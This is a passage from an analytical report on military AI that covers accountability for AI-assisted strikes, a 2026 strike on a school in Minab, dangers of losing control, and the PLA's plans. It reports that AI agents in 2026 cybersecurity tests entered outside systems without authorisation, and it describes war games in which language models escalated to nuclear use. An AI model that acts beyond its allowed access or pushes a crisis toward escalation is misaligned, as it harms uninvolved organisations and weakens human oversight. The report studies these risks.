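China's official position is even less developed on this point. In the passage of the working paper that Tsinghua CISS reproduces, China argues that autonomy outside the "killing chain" raises no humanitarian concerns, citing intelligence-gathering drones as an example. The next paragraph, however, counts observation as part of that chain. The software in the al-Baghdadi raid only detected a vehicle, and two men died. Jiang objected to AI that "excessively" affects war decisions, but China's two classes of weapon provide no test for that use of AI.

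A clause in the Senate's draft comes closest to a binding rule. It would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without the "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to NOTUS. That would extend the American standard from weapons to staff work, which accounted for most of the known uses of AI in the Iran campaign. But the draft does not define such judgment in planning, so an officer who approved fifty targets in a minute could still claim to have exercised it.

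## Who is accountable when AI contributes to a killing

If an officer approves fifty targets in a minute and one turns out to be a school, the army knows whom to question, because that officer signed off on every target. It is harder to decide whether blaming the officer would be fair, and much of Jiang's claim that military AI erodes accountability depends on the answer.

Legal and moral responsibility have different tests, and people often run them together:

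- A court can convict a person of a war crime, and a military can discipline its own members. Either usually requires proof of a guilty state of mind, or at least of a neglected duty.
- A state owes compensation when its forces break international law, even if no individual has committed a crime.
- A person can deserve moral blame for a death without having broken any law.

### The accountability-gap argument

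The philosopher Robert Sparrow first stated the argument in full in *Killer Robots* (2007), a paper about weapons that choose their own targets. He imagined an aircraft flown by AI that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have made clear they want to surrender. A court could try a human pilot who did this. Sparrow considered who could be held responsible when there is no pilot. The programmers may have warned that the system would sometimes attack the wrong people, and a machine that learns will make choices they could not foresee. The commander who ordered the mission did not order the massacre, and the more freely the machine chooses, the less the commander controls what it does. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it can't suffer.

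The reasoning has four steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a death only if they could have known that it might happen and had some control over whether it did.
2. AI can leave the operator, the commander and the maker without that knowledge or control.
3. The machine cannot answer for the death either.
4. So some wrongful deaths will have nobody to answer for them, which is the accountability gap.

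Sparrow argued that armies should not use such weapons at all, because fighting justly requires that someone can answer for the deaths. Jiang's claim that accountability would erode was milder, since it would hold even if AI only made deaths for which no one can answer more common.

The argument fits decision-support systems less well than autonomous weapons. An officer can refuse a proposed target, and so still has control, at least formally. But the officer may not know, for example, that the record behind the proposal is years out of date.

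### Three replies

Military lawyers often answer that commanders are responsible for whatever they deploy, which denies the second step. A gunner who fires over a hill can't see where the shell lands, but is still responsible because shells sometimes fall short and the gunner chose to fire near a village. Likewise, a commander only needs to know roughly how often the software makes mistakes, and in what conditions, to be responsible for a mistake they didn't foresee.

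This reply works when someone has measured the error rate and told the commander. If nobody has, the people responsible are those higher up who fielded an untested system, and under Hegseth's January memorandum they could include the board that waived the tests. The reply does not cover a well-tested system that kills the wrong people even when used carefully. Probably nobody is to blame for that, but the same is true when the guidance on a well-made bomb fails. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), therefore rejected Sparrow's conclusion about banning the weapons. They thought whether the risk of error falls fairly on the people exposed to it matters more than whether someone is to blame for each death.

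Another reply is that states are responsible whatever tools their armies use. This is consistent with the first three steps and contradicts only the claim that nobody is left to answer. The reply is legally correct. Rebecca Crootof, in *War Torts* (2016), accepted that an autonomous weapon could do serious harm without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and argued that the state should be liable for it. But taxpayers fund the compensation, and the people who made the decisions may hardly notice. A state also pays nothing unless it admits what happened or faces a court with jurisdiction over it.

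The third reply is that human armies already spread blame. In *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), Marcus Schulzke proposed dividing responsibility for an autonomous weapon among its developers, military officers and civilian leaders, much as armies already do for soldiers whose choices the chain of command limits. This challenges the assumption that AI makes accountability worse. An example from China's own history is the American bombing of its embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, which killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, and military databases still listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer doubted the target, but the strike went ahead. China never accepted that the bombing was an accident. The United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and the CIA dismissed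 one officer and reprimanded six.

Belgrade is good evidence that a large organisation can kill the wrong people without AI and leave nobody clearly to blame, but it doesn't show that AI would leave the problem unchanged. Investigators could question everyone who had handled the Belgrade target, whereas a language model can't reliably explain why it ranked one building above another. But software can log every query and every screen, which no human staff does, so AI could make responsibility easier to trace if armies kept the logs.

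### What a commander should have known

A commander who orders an unlawful attack is directly responsible for it. The doctrine of command responsibility is for commanders who gave no such order but failed to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a military commander is guilty if:

- the people who committed the crime were under the commander's effective control
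- the commander knew, or in the circumstances "should have known", that they were committing it or about to
- the commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, or to have it investigated and punished.

Under the Rome Statute's "should have known" standard, commanders can't avoid responsibility by not asking questions. A general who has read several reports that a targeting system relies on outdated records can't plead ignorance when it does so again. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets a slightly narrower test, which requires that the commander had information pointing to the crime. The United States has ratified neither treaty, but its military manual accepts the principle.

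The doctrine of command responsibility assumes that subordinates are human. Software has no intentions, so it can't commit a war crime that its commander failed to prevent. An officer who honestly accepts a wrong recommendation may not have committed one either, in which case the doctrine doesn't make the superior liable. A court would then have to consider whether the superior personally did something wrong, such as ordering staff to rely on a system known to be faulty.

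It can also be hard to say what a commander should have known about software that somebody else built. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes an officer with 90 seconds to approve a target recommended by an ally's model. The model's confidence is 0.94, and the legal adviser has 30 seconds to speak. According to the article, Australian commanders must take responsibility for recommendations they "neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit", and no published Australian doctrine sets the standard they have to meet. An officer in that position may not know whether the confidence score is reliable.

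### The Pentagon's position

A Pentagon official told NOTUS in June that the person operating an AI tool and that person's superiors, not the software, are accountable for whether its use is lawful. This policy adopts the first reply to Sparrow, and it rightly prevents an officer from blaming the machine. But the Pentagon can only assign legal responsibility by decree. Whether an operator also deserves blame depends on what the system showed them and how long they had to decide. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

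The official's formula can hold people far above the operator accountable, because the chain of command runs up to Hegseth and Trump. It leaves out the companies that make the software, and American courts have also protected such companies. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that had built the Aegis system on the ship that shot the plane down. In 1992 a federal appeals court threw out the claims because they arose from combat. An "any lawful use" contract also weakens the moral case against a vendor, since it gives the vendor no say in how the Pentagon uses the model.

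### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The deaths were probably between 150 and 175, and most of the dead were children. The figures come from different places:

- At least 175, according to Iran's ambassador to the UN, whom The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026) cited in March.
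- 168, according to Iranian state media, as the Associated Press reported in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.
- 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to Minab's prosecutor. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, gives the prosecutor's breakdown, which adds up to 155.
- 157, according to the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, as reported in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Shalev adds that 123 of them were children. Other accounts of the mission's report put the total at 156 or more.

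The monitoring group Airwars has recorded the victims' names and ages and counts more than 100 schoolchildren among them, according to its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. The later counts of 156 or 157 look more reliable than the ambassador's early figure because they agree closely and are more detailed.

Rona (2026) reports in *The Iranian School Strike* that the building had been part of a Revolutionary Guards navy base, but that the navy had stopped using it some years earlier. A US intelligence analyst recorded the change several years before the war, according to Shafirko (2026) in *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране*, a Russian state media summary of a Bloomberg story. The analyst used a digital tool that wasn't connected to the official database the military uses to choose targets, so the note never reached the commanders.

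Officers at US Central Command set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a news report on the preliminary inquiry quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *We Own the Minab Strike* (2026). Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, but Hegseth had cut it back sharply, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

A more serious allegation appeared in July. *Žurba, zastarjeli sistemi i srezan tim za zaštitu civila* (2026), an account of the background to the strike in the Bosnian newspaper Dnevni avaz, alleges that senior commanders knowingly ignored warnings in key databases that the intelligence was stale. The allegation needs better confirmation than this account. If it is true, the commanders had both the control and the reason for doubt that the first step of Sparrow's argument requires.

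### What AI had to do with it

Early and later accounts of the Pentagon's inquiry differ on AI's role. According to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, the internal report described in the New York Times attributed the misidentification to human error of a kind common in war, not to technology. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the unreleased review had found several causes, including excessive trust in AI and old intelligence and satellite images that nobody had updated in time, according to a summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026). *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from an American newsletter, names only AI as a cause in its headline, but its text also lists staff cuts and flawed intelligence.

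Bloomberg also reported that the Maven Smart System had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes. The same article quotes David Petraeus, a retired American general, as saying in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. This was his opinion, not a finding of the inquiry, but nothing in the public evidence contradicts it.

Even if Maven recommended the site, the original mistake may not have been Maven's. It may have passed on the outdated entry from the Defense Intelligence Agency, as human staff using the same database could have done. Or its image recognition software may have made the error by labelling a picture of a school as a military building. The published accounts do not show which happened, and there is no public evidence that Claude had any part in choosing this target.

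Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes the middle position that AI turned faulty intelligence into a decision faster and left fewer chances to check it, though it did not necessarily create that intelligence. This is plausible for the campaign as a whole but less certain for Minab, because officers may have reviewed first-day targets long before the war, and nobody has published how long they spent on this one. Speed was not the problem if they had weeks and still did not look at a recent photograph.

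Anthropic's two limits would not have prevented the strike on the school, even if Claude had been involved. Neither limit covered decision-support systems, so both would have allowed the strike as long as a person approved it.

### Who could answer for it

No machine is known to have attacked on its own authority at Minab, so the case differs from the one Sparrow imagined. Several people each had part of what was needed to prevent the deaths. The analyst knew the site had changed but had no say over the strike. The officers who set the coordinates did, but they may not have known about the school. Whoever left the analyst's tool unconnected to the targeting database probably never thought about Minab. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and armies had it long before AI. If the inquiry did find excessive trust in Maven, that trust made the problem worse by giving each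 person a reason to think someone or something else had checked.

The legal case against the United States as a state is the easiest to make, and it does not require proof that an officer meant to hit a school. Just Security notes that the Pentagon's manual has called the duty to take feasible precautions "a legal requirement" since 2023. The law also presumes that a site is civilian if there is doubt, according to the University of Western Australia's *Six months into the US‑Iran war, will there be any accountability*. An honest mistake after proper checks would not break these rules, but Lawfare argues that failing to keep "no strike" lists up to date could. The analyst's note suggests that the US government already held the information it needed.

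A person can be convicted of a war crime only if the attack was wilfully directed at civilians or launched indiscriminately, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*. The UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It found that the Minab school was the intended point of impact, which ruled out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base next door. It attributed the strike to a reckless failure to verify the target, according to Rona's *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026).

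Even sympathetic lawyers were not satisfied with the mission's reasoning. Rona thought the mission could have made a more convincing case. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejected the analysis, though its author considers the American and Israeli attack on Iran a crime of aggression. One difficulty is that an indiscriminate attack is normally one not aimed at a specific military target, but these officers aimed at a specific building that they apparently believed was military. "Reasonable grounds" is also a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply to any individual officer.

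American military law offers a more realistic route. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) proposes using Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which covers neglect of duty. A prosecutor would not have to prove intent to strike a school, only that an officer had a legal duty and culpably neglected it (Orenstein, quoted by Lawyers, Guns & Money). An officer who ignored a warning about old data would be the obvious defendant, but one who accepted a high-confidence recommendation with no warning on the screen would have a good defence. AI could therefore create a gap in individual responsibility, leaving the question of who decided that the screen did not need a warning.

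The Pentagon has the authority to apply its own chain-of-command principle. Its preliminary inquiry found in March that the United States had fired the missile, contrary to Trump's claims, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). An American official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Admiral Cooper acknowledged in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The UN mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, according to Shalev. The mission called on the United States to pay full compensation, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), but the White House and State Department dismissed its findings.

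Investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, but the inquiry was still unpublished in late October. The delay alone does not prove that nobody will be held accountable for the deaths, since the CIA took eleven months to discipline its staff over the Belgrade embassy bombing. In that case, however, the US government admitted the mistake within days and paid the victims within the year.

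### The records an investigator would need

To assign responsibility, an investigator has to reconstruct what each person knew and what they could have done about it. For a strike in which AI proposed the target, five kinds of record would do most of the work:

| Record | What it would settle about Minab |
|---|---|
| The models and versions used, with the operator's queries | whether Claude had any part |
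| The source and date of each item behind the recommendation | whether Maven repeated a stale entry or misread an image |
| What the screen showed, including warnings and confidence scores | whether the officer had reason to doubt |
| Time spent, and any checks made outside the system | whether anyone looked at a recent photograph |
| Who approved the target, and who waived or skipped a check | how far up the chain of command responsibility goes |

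The Cove proposes something similar for Australian units. The operator would read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and the origin of the data, and the commander would acknowledge each before authorising a strike. A later review would record the model, its confidence and the evidence used to verify the target. The legal adviser would also ask whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". At Minab, that question should have led somebody to look for a new picture. These are suggestions for units to try, and the Australian military does not require them.

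No government appears to have published a rule requiring such a record for every strike. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles call for "traceable" systems with auditable data sources, but do not specify what records officers must keep after an attack. The Senate's draft defence bill comes closer, as it would require targeting records and reports to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons. But the draft is not law, and those provisions might not cover a system like Maven. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have their operation logged, but exempts military systems.

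Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This use of AI is sensible, since software that compared old target files with recent images might well have flagged the school. But it also gives officers another system to rely on, and if that system wrongly clears a target, investigators will need its logs as well.

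## Loss of control and the Terminator comparison

Besides the erosion of accountability, Jiang Bin warned of 技术失控, which the ministry translated as "technological runaway". MLex's translation, "loss of technological control", is closer, because 失控 is an everyday word for losing control, for example of a skidding car, and doesn't imply that the technology has a will of its own. Chinese scholars also use 失控 for crises. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (roughly, "The impact of America's AI armaments on China–US strategic stability"), warn that handing decisions to AI could make a nuclear crisis escalate or even get out of control.

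Jiang Bin did not explain what he meant, and the phrase could cover four dangers. The right-hand column shows which of his words best fit each danger.

| Danger | What happens | Closest words in the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | a weapon does something its users did not intend, such as attacking the wrong target | algorithms with power over life and death |
| Runaway escalation | every system works as designed, but a crisis moves faster than leaders can follow | AI that "excessively" affects war decisions |
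| Arms race | each government controls its own weapons, but none dares to stop building them | AI without limits, in pursuit of "absolute" hegemony |
| Unintended aims | an AI system pursues goals its users did not set | *The Terminator* |

The film, which Dawn summarised as AI-controlled robots fighting humans, is about AI pursuing aims that people did not intend. In its backstory, the military trusts a network of defence computers to run everything, and the network decides that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war. The comparison is partly related to Jiang's other objections, since the disaster begins when people hand over too much control. But none of those objections depends on AI turning against its users. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could contribute to a nuclear war by speeding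 up escalation and flooding leaders with information.

### Malfunctions

Automated weapons killed people by mistake long before frontier models existed. During the 2003 Iraq war, largely automated American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. The system had misclassified the aircraft as incoming missiles. The crews could have overridden it but had very little time.

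Language models add errors that are harder to predict. Jiang Tianjiao, a Fudan University scholar and not the ministry's spokesman, said in a March interview that current models were not predictable, stable or secure enough for lethal autonomous weapons. In Fudan's summary of the interview, *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he warns that the models' errors in battle could have severe humanitarian consequences and raise the risk of international conflict. Amodei had given the Pentagon much the same reason for keeping Claude out of such weapons.

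Armies know how to reduce this danger by testing weapons before use and giving crews a way to stop them. Software makes one part of the problem worse because the same fault can appear on the same day in a thousand drones running the same program, while a tired gunner makes a single mistake.

### Crises that move too fast

Strategists call a crisis stable if neither side thinks it would gain by striking first. Ding and Jiang Tianjiao argue that American AI weakens this stability between the United States and China. China promises not to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends on enough missiles surviving an attack to hit back. If AI can find mobile launchers and submarines in masses of sensor data and improve American missile defences, fewer Chinese missiles would survive and get through. Washington might then be more tempted to strike first.

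Their other concern is time. They cite a Carnegie Mellon University team that worked with the US military and cut one decision process from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. The US government says that a human will always decide on nuclear use, but Ding and Jiang Tianjiao expect a leader with so little time to rely on the machine's assessment. That assessment could be wrong for several reasons:

- There are few real nuclear crises to train a model on.
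- Some bases and command systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so a model might take a conventional attack for the start of a nuclear one.
- An enemy can feed the system false radar signals.
- Developers who see China as an adversary may build that assumption into the system.

These mechanisms are plausible, but the evidence that AI has already entered American nuclear command is uneven. One of the article's examples, an upgrade to the data storage of a system that sends orders to nuclear forces, is not AI. Another is a 2018 prediction by an American general.

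### Language models as national leaders

Researchers cannot test language models in a real nuclear crisis, so they have put them in charge of imaginary countries. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had one model at a time control eight simulated nations for 14 simulated days. All five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts in a war game between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions.

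*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, which Payne ran at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more severe one, and only the player who had made the move learned that the escalation was unintended.

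By Payne's count, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (those meant for the battlefield) in 95% of the games, or 20 out of 21. The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns. In 76% of games, at least one side went as far as threatening a strategic attack, meaning one on the enemy's homeland. The models differed:

| Share of each model's games in which it reached this level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
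|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action, which the accident rule escalated to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options for giving ground, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

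GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Without one, it seldom went beyond nuclear signalling and lost every match against the other models. In games with a deadline, it always reached the tactical level and won 75% of the time. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

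The models also wrote out their reasoning. Gemini threatened to launch against enemy cities and added, "we either win together or perish together." Claude recognised in one game that it was in a dangerous spiral, then escalated sharply, writing that otherwise "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". GPT-5.2 described a set of nuclear strikes as "strictly limited to military targets", but an accident then turned them into all-out war. These texts read like Cold War strategy, which was probably in the models' training data. Payne acknowledges that they don't prove the stated reasons caused the choices.

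A larger test found less escalation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 76 escalation scenarios to eight American and Chinese models, varying the country and the wording and asking every question five times. No model chose nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did. Models chose to threaten nuclear force much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. The models that chose a threat or use most and least often, GLM and ERNIE respectively, were both Chinese.

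The gap between 95% and 2% is partly a matter of counting. Payne counted games, and each game had about 31 choices on average (16 turns for each of two players). If every choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be:

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

So a model that almost never picks a nuclear strike when asked once could still pick one in nearly half of all long crises. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules of Payne's game and from each side's moves provoking the other.

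### What the games cannot show

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game, so a leader could use nuclear weapons and win. The 95% figure may also be too high. It includes every action at or above tactical nuclear use on the scale, and a threat of strategic attack is higher on that scale. A game in which one side only made such a threat could count as nuclear use, although Claude once described that option as "staying below actual nuclear use".

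Small changes to the set-up can greatly reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with one small model. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57%, and reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48%. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature. One model is too little evidence for that conclusion, especially as some escalation remained. But the result does show that the behaviour behind headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI, the kind of coverage that Panda and Reddie (2026) describe in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, may depend as much on the prompt as on the model.

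Nobody outside government can test the systems that matter most. *Play to prevent* (2025), from the European Leadership Network, points out that the real decision-support tools are classified and that many do not exist yet. They will have their own instructions, data and safeguards, and in most plans they would advise a leader rather than replace one. Seven of the nine nuclear powers, including the United States and China, have said that humans will keep control of nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with their models', so their results cannot show whether a president's usual advisers would do better. People have also escalated in war games. Proud Prophet, a 1983 American game, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange.

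Researchers also don't know why the models escalate. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a newer game between two nuclear-armed AI players in a border dispute and calls for research into the cause. Without knowing the cause, a military could not be confident that a fix that worked in one game would work in a different crisis.

Games are better at exposing faults than at proving safety. *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) argues that they should serve as stress tests, and that no game run with language models should inform military planning without a separate, auditable case that it is safe to rely on. By that standard, the most useful finding is how often answers changed when a question was repeated. The eight models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of escalation prompts, and on 24% they recommended a nuclear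 option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked such a model only once would not learn that asking again might have produced the opposite advice.

### Agents that went beyond their tests

Until 2026, the idea that AI could act outside its instructions rested mostly on theory and laboratory experiments. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had entered outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In September, Anthropic concluded that its models had been told they were in a simulation, had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in those cases.

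These incidents were very different from *The Terminator*. The agents had been given hacking tasks, and the people setting up Anthropic's tests mistakenly gave its models internet access. But the agents took unauthorised actions against organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

The first implication for a military is that it has to build an agent's limits into the surrounding networks and permissions, and check that they work, because telling the agent where to stop is not enough. This is harder in a command system than in a laboratory, because a military agent would need access to real networks to be useful. Human approval of the final strike would not help much, since an agent could cause harm many steps earlier.

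An unauthorised intrusion could also start a crisis. If the Pentagon used an AI agent for the reported search of Chinese power grids that Beijing objected to in March, the agent might exceed its orders and damage something. Washington might know the damage was accidental, but Beijing would see only an American attack on its power supply. Payne's accident rule includes the same uncertainty. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons would not require a senior review of such an agent, because the directive does not cover cyber weapons.

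### The arms race

Ding and Jiang Tianjiao also consider arms-race stability, meaning how strongly one side's new weapons push the other to build more. They argue that the United States is using AI to secure absolute military superiority, which threatens China's ability to hit back after a nuclear attack, and that China has no choice but to respond. By this reasoning, unrestricted American adoption makes Chinese restraint too dangerous. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, a research centre at Fudan, similarly took the repeated emphasis on speed and scale in Hegseth's January memorandum as a sign of how determined the US military is to develop weapons at the pace of Silicon Valley.

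The American reply is that China will keep going even if the United States stops. If Washington waited for better safeguards, the PLA could gain the lead, and American forces would face an enemy that finds and strikes targets faster. The Nation (2026), a magazine critical of the policy, reports that the Pentagon's campaign to remove controls on new AI is being presented as absolutely necessary to stay ahead of China. Hegseth's instruction to accept "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed follows the same logic.

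Both arguments can be written as a simple game. Each government either races or holds back, and ranks the four possible results from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The American ranking comes first in each cell:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

With these rankings, racing is better for each side whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is what people usually mean by a race that nobody can leave.

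The rankings are an assumption, however. A government might value mutual restraint more than a lead in unreliable weapons. The 3 and the 4 would then swap, and the best response to restraint would be restraint. Each side would still race if it suspected the other of cheating, so much would depend on inspection. Inspecting military AI would be much harder than counting missile silos because, as Ding and Jiang Tianjiao point out, it can be hidden in ordinary computing facilities. They add that private companies now develop much of the technology, which gives governments less control over its spread than they had with nuclear weapons.

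Each side's argument also has a weakness. The American reply treats every safeguard as a delay, but testing a weapon before using it does not help China if the weapon would otherwise fail. The Nation predicts that the Pentagon's haste will produce flawed weapons as well as a faster race. The Chinese article presents Beijing's build-up as purely defensive, yet it also urges China to use the change in technology to "overtake on the bend" (弯道超车), an expression for passing a rival at a turning point. It also recommends AI for China's early-warning and command systems, arguing that this would give leaders more time and make crises more stable, but American officials could make the same argument for their own systems.

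### Which danger has the best evidence

The evidence is strongest for malfunction, because automated weapons have already killed people by mistake and language models still make errors that their makers cannot predict. The case that an arms race is under way is also good. Hegseth and Chinese scholars each cite the other country's progress as a reason to move faster, though that does not prove that neither country could stop.

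The evidence on unintended aims changed in 2026, when agents acted outside their instructions against real organisations. They did so while carrying out assigned work, however, and no publicly known case resembles a military system turning on its own side. Runaway escalation has the weakest direct support, since the evidence comes from simulations with conflicting results and no real crisis is known to have escalated because of AI. But it could kill far more people than any single malfunction, so governments have good reason to guard against it before the evidence is complete.

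The dangers can also combine. An arms race shortens testing, which makes malfunctions more likely, and a malfunction during a crisis can look like a deliberate attack. Jiang Bin's warning about loss of control is therefore reasonable even without the Terminator comparison. Hostile machines like those in the film are the least well-supported form of that risk.

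## Whether China's military follows the principles it urged

Jiang accused Washington of seeking "absolute military dominance" through AI. Many American analysts point out in response that the PLA wants the same advantage and is trying to buy the same kinds of systems. Jiang worded his objections as rules for every army, so it is fair to judge the PLA by them.

The PLA's conduct is harder to examine than that of US forces, whose use of AI in Iran is documented in testimony, court records and a UN report. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, and China has published no equivalent of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Outsiders have to rely on what Chinese leaders say they want, what the PLA tries to buy and what it displays publicly.

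### Intelligentised warfare

The PLA is preparing for what it calls intelligentised warfare (智能化战争), in which AI is used throughout sensing, command and weapons. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) explains that Chinese leaders treat this as a third stage of modernisation. Mechanisation brought in advanced machinery, and informatisation added networks and data. Intelligentisation adds AI, which is meant to analyse the data and speed up decisions.

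*Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (Stokes, 2024) says that Chinese scholars see modern war as a "systems confrontation". Each side fights as a network of sensors, command posts and weapons, and a force can win by paralysing the enemy's network without destroying its whole army. AI is meant to find the weak points and help strike them before the enemy can react. Speed is therefore as central to Chinese doctrine as it is to Hegseth's memorandum.

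Chai and Hsieh (2024), in *The Development and Challenges of China’s Military Intelligentization*, a study from a Taiwanese defence institute, trace how the idea entered official policy:

- July 2017: the government plans to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, with technology passing both ways between civilian and military users.
- October 2017: Xi Jinping tells the Communist Party's congress to speed up "military intelligentisation".
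- July 2019: a defence white paper uses the term "intelligentised warfare", a first for an official document, and sees early signs of it.
- October 2020: the party's Central Committee calls for all three stages to develop together, with a target date of 2027, the PLA's centenary.

Xi returned to the subject on 30 July 2026, when he told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, to increase the military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and gradually establish an "intelligent military system", according to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026). A week later, a reporter asked Senior Colonel Chen Xi, another defence ministry spokesperson, how the armed forces would carry out the speech. Chen repeated the phrase about gradually building an intelligent military system (逐步构建智能化军事体系) and promised to supply advanced combat power faster. The transcript is in China Military Online's *2026年8月上旬国防部例行新闻发布*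 (2026) (roughly, "The defence ministry's regular news release, early August 2026").

Chen did not mention human control, ethics or accountability, although Jiang had discussed all three five months earlier. The omission might be innocent, since Chen was giving a short answer about modernisation, but the three topics are also missing from Xinhua's account of Xi's speech, in which Xi named combat capability as the final test of success. The word "gradually" suggests that neither Xi nor Chen thinks the system exists yet.

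Some PLA writers expect people to take a much less direct part in fighting. In articles that Chai and Hsieh summarise, uncrewed weapons change from tools into "combat subjects" with varying degrees of autonomy, and AI replaces human decisions in some situations. People become "designers", who write their tactical ideas into algorithms before the battle and leave machines to carry out the plan. A designer could still claim to be leading, which is all that the Chinese text of Jiang's answer requires. Other PLA writers insist on human control during the fighting too. Neither group's writings are military orders, and Chai and Hsieh found many of the core concepts vague.

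### What the evidence can prove

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tender | a unit wanted a system | whether anyone supplied it |
| Contract award | a supplier agreed to build it | whether it works |
| Patent or research paper | engineers designed something or claim a result | whether anyone built it or repeated the result |
| Parade or arms fair | the hardware exists, at least as a model | whether its AI does what the maker says |
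| Training footage | troops have handled it | who or what chooses the targets |
| Official statement | leaders have set a goal | how close the PLA is to reaching it |

No public source gives a reliable overall picture of the PLA's use of AI. Nouwens concludes in *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2025) that nobody can accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its current forces. Experts quoted in Euronews' *‘AI is the key to global power status’* (2026) said much the same in June.

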